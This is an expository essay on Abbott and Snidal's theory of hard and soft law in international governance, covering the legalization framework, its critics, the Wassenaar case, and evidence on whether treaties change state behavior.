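# Kenneth W. Abbott and Duncan Snidal on Hard and Soft Law in International Governance

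## How the framework measures an international agreement

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* is an article about why states make some of their agreements strict and enforceable and leave others weak. Kenneth W. Abbott, a legal scholar, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, published it in 2000 in the journal International Organization. They argue that a weaker legal form is often the better choice for the states concerned, rather than a failed attempt at a stronger one. They take their method for measuring an agreement's legal strength from a companion article in the same issue, which they wrote with Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and Anne-Marie Slaughter.

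Courts and police enforce the law within a country, but no world government enforces treaties. Many political scientists therefore saw little reason to study international law. Realists, who explain world politics by power and national interest, regarded legal limits on states as weak or non-existent. If they were right, it is hard to explain why governments put so much effort into writing international law.

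Judith Goldstein, Miles Kahler, Keohane and Slaughter edited *Legalization and World Politics*, the special issue in which both articles appeared. In their *Introduction*, they cite several legal actions from a single year: a European court had ruled against Britain's ban on homosexuals in the armed forces, and a war crimes tribunal had indicted the president of Yugoslavia while NATO was bombing his country. Yet governments had left exchange rates without precise legal rules, and many Asian states preferred to avoid formal obligations. Lawyers had catalogued the new tribunals without explaining why governments set them up. Political scientists had theories of government behavior, but few had studied law. The editors wanted the two groups to work on the same question, which required a common vocabulary.

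Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) set out the framework in *The Concept of Legalization*. They measured how "legalized" an arrangement is by its degree of obligation, precision and delegation. They dropped the idea that law requires a sovereign with the power to coerce, a test that virtually no international institution passes. They called this a working definition and declined to settle the old argument over whether international law is "really" law.

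### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds those who accept it. A binding commitment is subject to the general rules of international law. States must perform it in good faith even after their preferences change, and a state that breaks it and causes injury owes reparation, whether or not anyone can show intent. Once bound, governments must also argue from the rule's text, purpose and history, because appeals to interest or power alone no longer count as legitimate.

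Abbott and colleagues rank obligation on a six-step scale. Unconditional duties are at the top, such as the rule in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that an embassy's archives are inviolable at any time and in any place. Duties with a condition or an escape clause are partway down. The UN climate convention, for example, obliges its parties to act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own development priorities. At the bottom, the drafters expressly deny any intent to create legal duties, as governments did in their 1992 principles on forests, whose title begins "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement".

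Precision is how clearly a rule states what conduct it requires, allows or forbids. The scale runs from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation, through rules that leave broad areas of discretion, to wording so loose that nobody can tell whether a state has complied. The North American Free Trade Agreement's side agreement on labor is toward the vague end, since it requires the parties to "provide for high labor standards". A precise rule need not be a strict one. For example, drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

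The effect of a vague rule depends on who interprets it. Domestic lawmakers can write "do not drive recklessly" because courts will decide, case by case, what counts as reckless. Most international rules have no such court behind them, so governments interpret the rules that apply to their own conduct, and vague wording leaves them wide discretion. Where a court does exist, vague wording gives the court more power instead. At the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of every crime because it wanted to avoid giving the court broad authority.

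Delegation is how far third parties, such as courts or agencies, may interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. For disputes, the scale starts at political bargaining, where each side can refuse any proposal without giving a legal reason. Non-binding arbitration is about halfway up. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), essentially used this system. Binding arbitration ranks higher, and courts with general jurisdiction to which private people can bring cases directly rank highest. A separate scale covers rule-making and implementation, from a forum for negotiation up to an agency that issues binding regulations and enforces them centrally.

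The definition of legalization leaves out both compliance and the content of the rules. Abbott and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to ask whether legalization makes states obey, which would be circular if obedience were part of the definition. They also wanted to compare treaties with nonbinding conference declarations as legal instruments, and the two can have exactly the same content. As a result, a high score doesn't indicate how much a treaty requires. A treaty obliging its parties to cut pollution by one percent could score as high as one obliging them to end it.

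### Eight combinations

Abbott and Snidal mark a high level of each property with a capital letter, a moderate level with a small letter and a low level with a dash, so {O,P,D} is an agreement with high obligation, precision and delegation. A property marked with a dash can still be present. For example, a consultative body in which governments bargain with one another counts as low delegation. A body that monitors states or offers non-binding arbitration counts as moderate delegation (d), and only strong judicial or independent administrative powers count as high delegation (D). Small letters describe middling cases such as the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, the Soviet bloc's economic organization, which Abbott and Snidal code as {o,p,-}.

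Abbott and colleagues simplify further in their main table and use only high and low, which leaves eight combinations.

| Row | Notation | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | {O,P,D} | High | High | High | WTO agreement on intellectual property |
| II | {O,-,D} | High | Low | High | Competition rules of the European Economic Community |
| III | {O,P,-} | High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
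| IV | {-,P,D} | Low | High | High (in fact moderate) | Agenda 21, the 1992 UN plan for sustainable development |
| V | {O,-,-} | High | Low | Low | Vienna Ozone Convention |
| VI | {-,-,D} | Low | Low | High (in fact moderate) | World Bank |
| VII | {-,P,-} | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act |
| VIII | {-,-,-} | Low | Low | Low | Balance of power |

The rows run roughly from most to least legalized. Abbott and colleagues give the most weight to obligation, which they call a "peculiarly important facet" of legalization, and then to delegation, because third-party interpretation is so central to legal institutions. Precision comes last. A court or agency with enough authority can supply it later, as happened with the European competition rules, which the drafters left mostly vague and which judges and officials developed into a detailed body of law. Abbott and colleagues therefore treat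 many row II arrangements as virtually equal to those in row I.

Abbott and colleagues also warn against reading the table as a strict ranking. They attach no numbers to their weights, but if obligation were worth three points, delegation two and precision one, Agenda 21 would score three (delegation plus precision) and so would the Vienna Ozone Convention (obligation alone). A slight change in the weights could put either one ahead. Abbott and colleagues say that which of the two is more legalized depends on the details of each. "High" delegation also means something different in the lower rows of the table. Agenda 21 and the World Bank score high only in the sense that agencies administer programs and make operating decisions. Real judicial power is almost never combined with low obligation.

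Abbott and colleagues call legalization "hard" only when obligation, precision and delegation are all high, or at least obligation and delegation are. In their framework, soft law is anything weaker on one or more of these dimensions. This category is much wider than that of many other writers, who limit the term to non-binding instruments. It includes many treaties that an international lawyer would readily call binding law.

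The ozone treaties show how an arrangement's place in the table can change. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was binding, but governments wrote most of its commitments in general terms, or even as exhortations, and created no institution with independent authority to apply them. That makes it {O,-,-}. The 1987 Montreal Protocol set elaborate and quite precise binding rules on substances that destroy ozone, but still delegated no significant authority, so it is {O,P,-}. The parties later added a procedure for reviewing states that fail to comply, which Abbott and colleagues rank below third-party dispute settlement. By Abbott and Snidal's criteria, this monitoring would probably now earn the protocol a small d.

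In the table, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation between the Cold War blocs in Europe, differs from the Montreal Protocol only in obligation. Both are rated as precise, and both delegate little. The table somewhat overstates the Final Act's precision. Abbott and colleagues call it "moderately precise" in their text, which would be {-,p,-} in the three-level shorthand, but the table has only two levels. The governments at Helsinki ruled out registering the text with the United Nations as a treaty, and so signaled that international law did not govern it. If one party to the Montreal Protocol breaks its word, another can make a legal claim and seek legal remedies, whereas a government with a grievance under the Final Act can protest and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues left to further research whether that difference changes much in practice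 when there is no strong court, but they noted that states frame their agreements with great care, which suggests that governments believe it does.

### Is this a measure of law?

Within a year, the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the law professor Stephen Toope criticized the measure because they thought it captured only a small part of law. In *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, Finnemore and Toope (2001) suggested that "legal bureaucratization" would be a more accurate name for the phenomenon. Their most obvious evidence is customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding. Much of the law on self-defense is custom, which a framework that looks at treaties and tribunals hardly covers. They also doubted that precision and delegation are marks of law at all. States settle maritime boundaries on the basis of "equity", a very vague term, and the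 results are influential and widely respected. Outside Europe, human rights law works without any compulsory court.

Finnemore and Toope's deeper objection is that the framework's account of obligation is circular. Abbott and colleagues describe a legal obligation by its consequence, which is that the procedures and forms of argument of international law apply. Finnemore and Toope say this leaves open why anyone should feel bound. They base obligation on legitimacy instead, arguing that people feel obliged to obey law when its rules are public, general, reasonably stable and possible to follow, and when those under the law had a part in making it. On this view, legitimacy comes before the three dimensions and helps to explain them. The view also challenges the idea that states choose soft law from a set of ready-made options, since principles such as precaution in environmental law developed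 gradually through argument and practice, and no government selected them at a particular moment.

They added that contributors to the special issue gained little from the concept of legalization. Beth Simmons, writing on monetary law, used only obligation and recast it as credible commitment (a promise that others believe because breaking it would hurt whoever made it), an idea political scientists already had. Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink, writing on human rights in Latin America, found the least compliance where legalization was highest.

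The editors, Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues (2001), gave a short and rather testy answer in *Response to Finnemore and Toope*. Adapting a quip attributed to Mark Twain, they said that criticizing other people's concepts is admirable and much easier than producing one's own. They argued that Finnemore and Toope had offered neither a coherent alternative as broad as they wanted nor a research program to test their many empirical claims. The editors also protested that their own argument had been dynamic and concerned with process.

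They are right on the first point. "Legitimacy" is much harder to score from a document than whether a treaty sets up a court, and a researcher comparing hundreds of agreements needs something that can be scored. The claim to be dynamic is harder to accept. Abbott and colleagues had written that the special issue compared fixed situations and was "not suitable" for analyzing change over time, and Keohane and Slaughter co-wrote both texts.

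Abbott and colleagues anticipated the problem of circularity. In a note, they assume that states accept international law in general, and they measure only whether states accept a particular rule as part of it. This is a reasonable way to sort agreements, since one can tell a contract from a casual promise without a theory of why people keep contracts. But a capital O is not enough to predict that a government will feel bound. That prediction also requires the theory that Finnemore and Toope found missing. Abbott and Snidal say that they do not treat custom systematically, so their framework is a tool for agreements that states negotiate and write down.

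The legal scholar Kal Raustiala raised a more technical objection, which is also more damaging to the measure itself. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) distinguishes three features of an agreement: its legality (whether it is legally binding), its substance (how much policy change it demands) and its structure (its provisions for monitoring and penalties). Substance and structure are matters of degree, but he insists that legality is not, so an agreement is either a treaty or a pledge. He cites David Hume's remark that half rights and half obligations are "perfect absurdities" in law.

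Vague wording does not make a law soft. An American statute requires the president to use whatever means he thinks "necessary and proper" to free citizens held hostage by a foreign government, and nobody calls it soft law. Weak prospects of enforcement do not make a law soft either, since many rules of constitutional law will never come before a judge. There are borderline cases, such as the exchange of notes between Qatar and Bahrain that the International Court of Justice found to be a treaty, but Raustiala regards them as highly unusual. He leaves precision out of his scheme because whether it helps depends heavily on who reviews compliance and can fill in the details later.

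Comparing this with the six-step scale for obligation shows that the scale mixes legal status with content. The bottom of the scale is about legal status, where the drafters say that the text does not bind. Much of the middle is about how much members have promised to do. When the International Monetary Fund's articles require members to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, the articles are fully binding but the promise is weak. The authors had excluded content from the definition, yet the scale counts it as part of obligation. Their coding is also inconsistent. "Hortatory" duties belong in the lower half of the scale, yet the Vienna Ozone Convention, which uses hortatory language, gets a capital O and is marked down for precision instead. The note explaining what they are measuring describes a rule as "binding or not binding", which is Raustiala's view almost word for word.

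The small o is the weakest part of the notation. This weakness affects the eight-row table much less, because the table allows only high and low, so a reader can treat the O as the answer to a yes-or-no question. The codings of the ozone treaties and the Helsinki Final Act are the same either way.

Scholars disagree about how to distinguish hard law from soft law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, describe an ongoing division between legal positivists, who see law as either binding or not, and rationalists, who see hard and soft law as tools for different situations. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, prefer to treat the two as a continuum. Part of the disagreement is over what "soft" describes. Raustiala would say that the Vienna Convention was law from the day it entered into force, and that it was soft because it required so little.

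## Why states choose hard law or soft law

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal treat the legal form of an agreement as a choice that governments make by weighing benefits and drawbacks. Hard law offers governments greater benefits than soft law, but it is harder to negotiate and leaves them less freedom. Abbott and Snidal offer hypotheses about when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, but do not claim to provide a full theory of law.

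### What hard law buys

The main benefit of hard law is that it makes commitments credible. A government that has promised to cut tariffs or scrap missiles may later do better by breaking its word. Its partners know this, and will concede little in return for a promise they don't believe. Private firms can post a bond or put money in escrow, but Abbott and Snidal regard such devices as more costly than law. Hard law makes a promise believable by making the consequences of breaking it worse. A court or arbitrator decides what the words mean, so a government cannot simply declare its own conduct lawful. Many international rules also become part of domestic law. American courts, for example, can apply the international prohibition of torture.

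A breach of law also damages a government's reputation, because other states may doubt its other legal promises. Governments try to limit this damage by presenting a breach as a special case. In the nineteenth century the United States frequently broke its treaties with Indian tribes and worked hard to distinguish those treaties from its agreements with European powers. Abbott and Snidal infer that the breaches would otherwise have hurt American credibility everywhere.

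Credibility matters most when cooperation brings large gains but each party is tempted to cheat, and cheating would seriously harm the others. It matters even more when cheating is also hard to detect, as in arms control, because outside inspectors can then provide assurance that the parties cannot give one another. It matters least in coordination problems, such as choosing a common technical standard, because nobody gains by departing from a standard that everyone else uses. Even then, a state that would benefit greatly from moving the whole group to a different standard may need a legal restraint. Politicians also use hard law against domestic rivals. A government that expects to lose office can sign a strict treaty to bind its successors.

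Hard law also makes later dealings easier. Governments that have agreed on rules and procedures don't have to bargain over the basics each time a problem comes up, and the rules limit which arguments and remedies are open to them. Shaffer and Pollack give the example of the WTO, with its committees, regular reviews of members' trade policies and dispute panels.

Hard law gives a state with a grievance more ways to press a violator, since the state can sue as well as protest or retaliate. Legal proceedings can also change the politics around them. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* points out that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was only one of many bodies putting pressure on Serbia, but the others then had to act while a prosecution was under way.

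The last benefit of hard law is that it helps governments deal with gaps in a treaty. No treaty provides for everything that might happen, so every treaty is what economists call an incomplete contract. Trying to cover every case wastes effort, can fix a bad rule in place and may prevent agreement altogether. Governments can instead write a general rule and give a court or agency the power to fill in the details, as they did with the European competition rules.

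### Four reasons to accept less

Contracting costs are the time, effort and political capital that governments spend on negotiating and adopting an agreement. They rise with the number of parties, disagreement over who gains most and the difficulty of getting approval at home. Governments can reduce them by relaxing obligation, through exceptions, reservations or wording that only urges compliance. They can also relax precision by leaving the hardest points vague. When the United States wanted other rich countries to copy its law against bribing foreign officials, it met strong resistance in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Members began with a non-binding recommendation in 1994 and adopted a binding convention only in 1997.

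Governments that use soft law to make agreements easier to conclude give up some of the assurance that hard law would have provided. Chatham House's *Influence of soft law grows in international governance* (2021) gives lower decision costs as a reason for soft law's growing appeal, but warns that soft law also lets states avoid legal obligations on important subjects. This advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Guzman and Meyer point out that most governments face no serious legislative check when they make treaties. Even an American president, who needs two-thirds of the Senate for a formal treaty, can often use an agreement that requires a simple majority in both houses or no vote at all.

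Sovereignty costs are what a state loses when an agreement limits its freedom of decision or gives authority to an outside body. They are low in technical matters and high in national security. They are also high when an outside body comes between a state and its own citizens, which is one reason the United States has resisted the International Criminal Court. When these costs are high, the natural response is to limit delegation, because nobody can be sure how a court will interpret a rule in 20 years. States can keep a rule binding and precise but refuse to set up a court, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. Each state then remains the final judge of its own conduct, but no neutral body can settle disputes over what the rule means.

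The third reason is uncertainty. Abbott and Snidal use a distinction from economics between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. They suggest that governments facing unknown odds tend to prefer a familiar outcome, including the status quo, and so may refuse a precise and binding rule on a problem that scientists barely understand. The parties can relax precision and accept a general duty, or relax obligation and adopt detailed guidance that does not bind, as in Agenda 21. A body with moderate powers can then collect information and propose changes. Combining vague wording with a strong court would be a poor solution, because it would replace uncertainty about the problem with uncertainty about how judges will rule. Soft law gives the parties time to learn, but meanwhile they have little assurance about one another's behavior.

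Guzman and Meyer object to explanations of this kind that depend on governments disliking risk. A soft agreement makes it easier for a state to escape its promise, but also for its partners to escape theirs, so the state's total risk may rise. States also have thousands of legal commitments, so, like an investor with many shares, they have less reason to worry about the risk in any one. The objection works against a simple appeal to caution but is weaker against the argument from learning, because even a government indifferent to risk has reason to keep its options open if it expects to know much more in five years.

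The fourth reason is compromise, for which governments may relax any of the three properties. They can soften one disputed clause so that the rest of a package goes through, or adopt wording that each side can accept for its own reasons. Compromise can also help governments with different time horizons agree. A government that cares mostly about the next few years may accept a non-binding text whose burdens seem remote, while its partners hope that years of meetings and argument will change its position. Neither side can be sure who will gain from such a bargain. American negotiators and the American public, for instance, underestimated how much the Helsinki accords would matter in the long run. Vague wording can also hide a disagreement that returns when someone has to apply the text.

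States of unequal power also need to compromise. Weak states tend to want hard law because it protects them from pressure, while strong states can get their way by other means and dislike being bound. But ruling by pressure alone takes a lot of resources. From the mid-1950s the Soviet Union turned the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance from an instrument of control into something closer to a bargain, in which the Eastern European states accepted Soviet dominance in exchange for cheap, secure supplies of fuel and raw materials. Moscow could still use force, and did so in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

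### From COCOM to Wassenaar

Abbott and Snidal use the replacement of COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, as an example of compromise. The United States and its allies founded COCOM in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members before they closed it in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in July 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Abbott and Snidal say the United States accepted a much softer arrangement in return for agreed lists of controlled items and about twice as many participants.

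Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, gives more detail. In 1993 the United States proposed a new body to address threats such as the weapons programs inspectors had discovered in Iraq. It wanted Russia to give up contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft before joining. The Europeans thought an arrangement without Russia would have little effect or legitimacy, and they and Japan were willing to admit Russia first and deal with Iran later. Talks deadlocked in December 1994, and in June 1995 the United States agreed to Russian participation.

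Wassenaar changed who made the decisions more than it reduced members' obligations. Obligation was already low under COCOM, an informal arrangement that rested on no treaty and could not force members to accept its recommendations. COCOM members needed one another's unanimous consent to sell a controlled item to a target country, whereas under Wassenaar each government decides on its own exports, and members exchange information and consult. This lowered sovereignty costs and allowed states with very different views of Iran to take part. But the United States lost its power to block an ally's sale, and critics complained that Wassenaar was little more than a system for reporting arms transfers.

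Other parts of the Wassenaar case fit the argument less well. Soft law is supposed to be easy to negotiate, yet these talks took more than two years, and for much of that time no multilateral control body existed. The members also failed to agree on which countries were pariahs. Of the four reasons for soft law, compromise explains Wassenaar best and contracting costs explain it worst, at least judging by the time and effort the governments actually spent. A harder agreement might have taken even more, or failed, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

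### Contracts, covenants and private interests

So far the argument treats an agreement as a contract, a bargain between parties who each want something. Abbott and Snidal say it can also be a covenant, through which the parties express a shared moral commitment. Rationalists, who explain politics by interests and incentives, favor the first view. Constructivists, who believe that argument and shared norms shape what states want, favor the second. Abbott and Snidal compare the two approaches to a hammer and a wrench and see no need to choose between them, though they lean toward the rationalist view.

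Abbott and Snidal combine explanations based on interests and on values by looking at how people use law in practice. Governments that sign a treaty for selfish reasons still defend themselves by appealing to principle, and campaigners with moral aims plan strategically and appeal to the interests of those they want to persuade. A state that violates a treaty may fear retaliation, and it may also feel, or hear from others, that states ought to keep their promises. Hard law strengthens both the fear and the sense of obligation, which affects the choice of legal form. Supporters of a norm may want a binding treaty partly for the moral weight of the word "binding", even where no court will ever hear a case.

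Private groups that press governments for agreements often want a different form of law than their governments would choose. An activist group usually prefers hard law because it has far less power than a state to make violators comply, and so relies on courts and binding rules. A firm or group that expects to lose from the rules will resist hard law for the same reason. The companies that pushed for the WTO agreement on intellectual property were unusually successful in obtaining both a duty on governments to change domestic law and access to a strong international dispute system. Soft law appeals to private groups because only states can be parties to treaties, and Chatham House observes that companies, social movements and individuals find it easier to join in making soft law.

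Abbott and Snidal draw partly on public choice research, which treats officials as people pursuing their own careers and influence. Officials will often prefer soft law, which leaves them free to change course, but may seek hard law when an international rule protects their agency from opponents at home. A government may therefore sign a strict treaty because one ministry or industry won a domestic fight, and outsiders can infer little from the signature about what the country as a whole would gain.

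### Guzman and Meyer's explanations

Guzman and Meyer believe that no single theory can explain all soft law, and they offer four explanations. They use "soft law" in its more common sense of nonbinding rules.

Guzman and Meyer's simplest case is coordination. When no state will want to deviate, a non-binding text works as well as a treaty, and officials can often conclude the non-binding text with less paperwork. Under the Paris memorandum on port inspections, for example, 27 maritime authorities follow common procedures for checking ships. Guzman and Meyer admit that this gives no general way to predict which form states will choose, since a treaty would work too.

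Their second explanation, loss avoidance, adds a drawback of hard law that Abbott and Snidal do not emphasize. When a firm breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay damages, which transfer value to the other side. Sanctions between states mostly destroy value. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, which its partner does not gain. Retaliation, such as a punitive tariff, hurts both sides. Guzman (2003) had already described treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as design choices that each increase what a state loses by violating a treaty. A larger loss deters some violations, but it also makes the remaining ones more harmful to the parties as a group.

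Suppose, for illustration, that the parties would violate a soft agreement 20 percent of the time and a hard one 15 percent of the time, and that each violation avoided is worth 20 to them jointly. The gain from hard law's better compliance is 0.05 × 20 = 1. Suppose also that each violation leads to joint sanction losses of 2 under soft law and 10 under hard law. Expected sanction losses then rise from 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 to 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, an increase of 1.1. Soft law is therefore better by 0.1, even though hard law produces more compliance.

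The result is sensitive to small changes. If hard law cut violations to 14 percent instead of 15, the gain of 1.2 would exceed the extra sanction losses of 1.0, so the parties should choose hard law.

Guzman and Meyer's third explanation, which they call the delegation theory, is that soft law lets a leading state change the rules by openly breaking them and inviting others to follow. The delegation is to that state rather than to a court. They expect governments to want this when they are unsure that today's rules will suit the future, when they doubt that they could renegotiate them, and when one state or a small group could lead the rest to a new rule. Their example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members follow non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports that ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated a deal with India anyway in 2005 and 2006, and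 in September 2008 the group agreed to allow the trade. The danger is that weak consequences for violations also encourage ordinary cheating.

Guzman and Meyer's fourth and last explanation for soft law, "international common law", covers rulings by international courts and standards from international organizations that interpret binding rules without being binding themselves. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that a country may use force to defend an ally only if the ally has suffered an armed attack. The judgment bound only those two states, but lawyers in other countries now use it to interpret the law of self-defense. States that want deeper cooperation can therefore agree on a vague treaty with reluctant partners and set up a court to develop it. Abbott and Snidal would count that combination as hard law, so this explanation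 is close to their fourth benefit of hard law, the power to fill gaps.

### Prediction or hindsight

Ku and Diehl (2009), whose reader *International Law* reprints Abbott and Snidal's article, conclude from it that the form of international law comes from "explicit choice". But an outsider sees only the choice and has to guess how governments weighed their reasons, so one can explain a hard treaty by saying that credibility mattered most and a soft one by saying that sovereignty costs or uncertainty did.

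Abbott and Snidal's reasoning supports both hard and soft law for arms control. Cheating is tempting and hard to detect, which favors hard law, but arms control also concerns national security, where sovereignty costs are highest, which favors soft law. They give no rule for deciding which consideration matters more. They offer their examples as illustrations, without formal criteria for coding them, and have no measure of sovereignty costs independent of the agreements those costs are supposed to explain. A year earlier, Lipson had made a similar complaint about the wider family of theories to which theirs belongs, in which self-interested states use institutions to make cooperation easier. He found it "too indeterminate" to explain the Wassenaar Arrangement, and thought that security fears and shared norms had also shaped the result.

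The list of motives may also be incomplete. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states sometimes create soft law to weaken hard law they dislike, citing the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. None of Abbott and Snidal's four reasons covers that motive. Adding it makes the theory more realistic, but it also gives analysts another way to explain a state's choice after the fact.

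The theory is more useful for comparisons than for single cases. It implies that, of two otherwise similar agreements, the one that touches national security more closely should delegate less. A researcher could test this by ranking subjects by sensitivity before looking at the treaties. The closest the article comes to such a comparison is a study by Doremus, which Abbott and Snidal mention in a note, of how the United States protected three of its industries abroad. In biotechnology, where bargaining power was fairly equal, the United States worked through the legalized patent regime. In software, where it had a moderate advantage, it used its own power to enforce copyright rules. In semiconductors, where it was strongest, it relied on political bargaining with one country at a time. The United States relied less on law where it had more power, as Abbott and Snidal would expect, though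 three industries in one country are a small sample.

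## Whether hard law changes behavior and soft law becomes hard

Abbott and Snidal explain why governments choose one legal form over another, but they leave open whether a harder form changes what governments do after they sign, and whether soft agreements tend to turn into hard ones. Both questions matter for their theory, because hard law can make a promise credible only if it makes a government lose more by breaking that promise, and a government that accepts soft law as a first step needs some reason to expect further steps.

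### Three human rights norms in Latin America

*International Human Rights Law and Practice in Latin America* (Lutz and Sikkink 2000) compares how far governments respected the ban on torture, the ban on "disappearances" (in which state agents seize people and then deny knowing where they are) and the right to democratic governance. The ban on torture was the most legalized of the three. A widely ratified convention defines torture in detail, and courts outside the region had taken up cases, including the British House of Lords in its 1999 ruling on Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet. Disappearances had no regional convention of their own until 1994. For democracy, members of the Organization of American States relied largely on a 1991 resolution and a treaty amendment that did not enter into force until 1997.

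Governments improved in all three areas during the 1990s, but least on torture, where they should have improved most if legalization were the main influence on behavior. Compliance was highest on democratic governance. Lutz and Sikkink credit a "norms cascade", a broad regional shift toward accepting a set of human rights norms at once. This explanation is rather loose, and they acknowledge that Cass Sunstein, who invented the term, neither defined it precisely nor showed how a cascade works in practice.

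The comparison does not show that the law on torture failed. Torture happens in secret, often in police stations that a national government barely controls, while a canceled election is obvious to everyone. Governments may also write detailed rules on torture because the problem is so persistent. When Amnesty International surveyed torture in 1975, it had received allegations in the previous year about every Latin American country except Costa Rica. The three areas are also not really separate cases, since almost every country that practiced disappearance also practiced torture.

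The figures are no better in the rest of the world. According to *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, since the torture convention became binding in 1987, an average of 83 percent of states each year had ratified it and violated it at least minimally, and 42 percent had violated it systematically. But a count of violations does not show how much torture there would have been without the convention.

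### Why compliance rates mislead

States choose which agreements to join and what form those agreements take, so states under hard law differ from states under soft law before either kind of law applies to them. Imagine 100 governments, 50 of which have already decided to stop logging protected forests. Forty of those 50 join a strict treaty, and the other 60 governments sign a declaration. Compliance is then 100 percent under the treaty and 17 percent (10 of 60) under the declaration, even though neither text changed anyone's behavior.

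George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related argument in a 1996 article that Simmons and Steinberg (2006) reprint in *International Law and International Relations*. They accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but argued that this is because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Selection can also make hard law look less effective than it is, if governments save it for problems where the temptation to cheat is strongest. Abbott and Snidal's theory predicts that they will, so simply comparing compliance rates is a poor test of the theory.

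Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to look beyond single cases in a 2022 synthesis in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. They pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis. Because the outcomes were as different as child labor and trade flows, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, the number of standard errors by which an estimate differs from zero. A Z-statistic rises with sample size as well as effect size, so the pooled results are better evidence of whether treaties had effects than of how large those effects were.

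Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. In those five fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference.

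The study did not test hard law as Abbott and Snidal define it. Every agreement in it was a treaty, so it cannot compare binding agreements with non-binding ones. Bodies that hear complaints or oversee members are forms of delegation, but the study found no benefit from them. Penalties appear in the legalization framework only near the top of one of its two scales for delegation. If the finding is right, penalties are the part of delegation that matters most, and few governments accept them.

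The timing of the effects also gives some reason to doubt that binding force is what changes behavior. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from signature, much smaller ones from ratification and none from entry into force, yet a signature alone does not usually bind a state to carry out a treaty. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, or make most of their changes before ratifying, which leaves little to measure later.

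Selection affects the result on enforcement too, because a government that expects to comply has less to fear from penalties. The researchers planned to group treaties by enforcement mechanism before they saw the data, as their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows. But the protocol's examples included "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties, which is a broader idea of enforcement than sanctions and expulsion.

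Hoffman urged governments negotiating a pandemic treaty to include enforcement. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted an agreement in May 2025, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a comment published that year, calls it "soft" international law. The comment recommends monitoring through a mix of self-reporting and independent review, but concedes that critics routinely question the reliability of states' existing self-assessments. The synthesis found no benefit from these kinds of oversight and transparency tools, and the agreement is too new to show whether they would work here.

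### How precise trade rules can mobilize opponents

Trade treaties did best in the synthesis, but Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin had given a reason for caution about copying the legalized trade system in other fields. In *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics* (2000), which Simmons and Steinberg also reprint, they argued that stricter and more precise rules may make governments keep their existing trade promises but make new ones harder to obtain.

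Their argument starts from what an industry knows before a negotiation. If a deal will affect n of the N industries with an interest in trade, but nobody knows which ones, each industry puts its chance of being affected at n/N. Lobbying costs C and brings a benefit B only to an affected industry, so it is worthwhile if (n/N) × B is greater than C. If 10 of 100 industries will be affected, B is 5 and C is 1, the expected benefit is only 0.5, so industries do not lobby. Once a precise draft identifies the 10, each of them compares the full benefit of 5 with the cost of 1 and starts lobbying.

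Exporters receive the same information, but Goldstein and Martin expect it to help opponents of free trade more. Decades of reciprocal trade deals had already given exporters good reason to organize. A protected firm also knows which tariff it is about to lose, while an exporter knows only that a market will open and that foreign rivals will compete for it too.

After a deal is signed, precision favors open trade. If a government breaks the rules and its partner publishes a list of the goods it will tax in return, exporters of those goods have a strong reason to press their government to comply. A list can also quickly mobilize people in the country making the threat. In a 1995 dispute over access to the Japanese market, the United States announced 100 percent tariffs on Japanese luxury goods, including cars worth more than $30,000. American Lexus dealers lobbied hard against the plan, and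 the two governments settled at the last minute.

The evidence for an anti-trade reaction is thin. Goldstein and Martin counted trade bills in the US House of Representatives that offered an industry some other benefit in place of direct protection. Such bills rose from 13 percent of the total in 1991–94 to 38 percent in 1995–98, after the WTO replaced the GATT. But these were only about 6 and 18 bills, and the share had already reached 28 percent in 1979–82.

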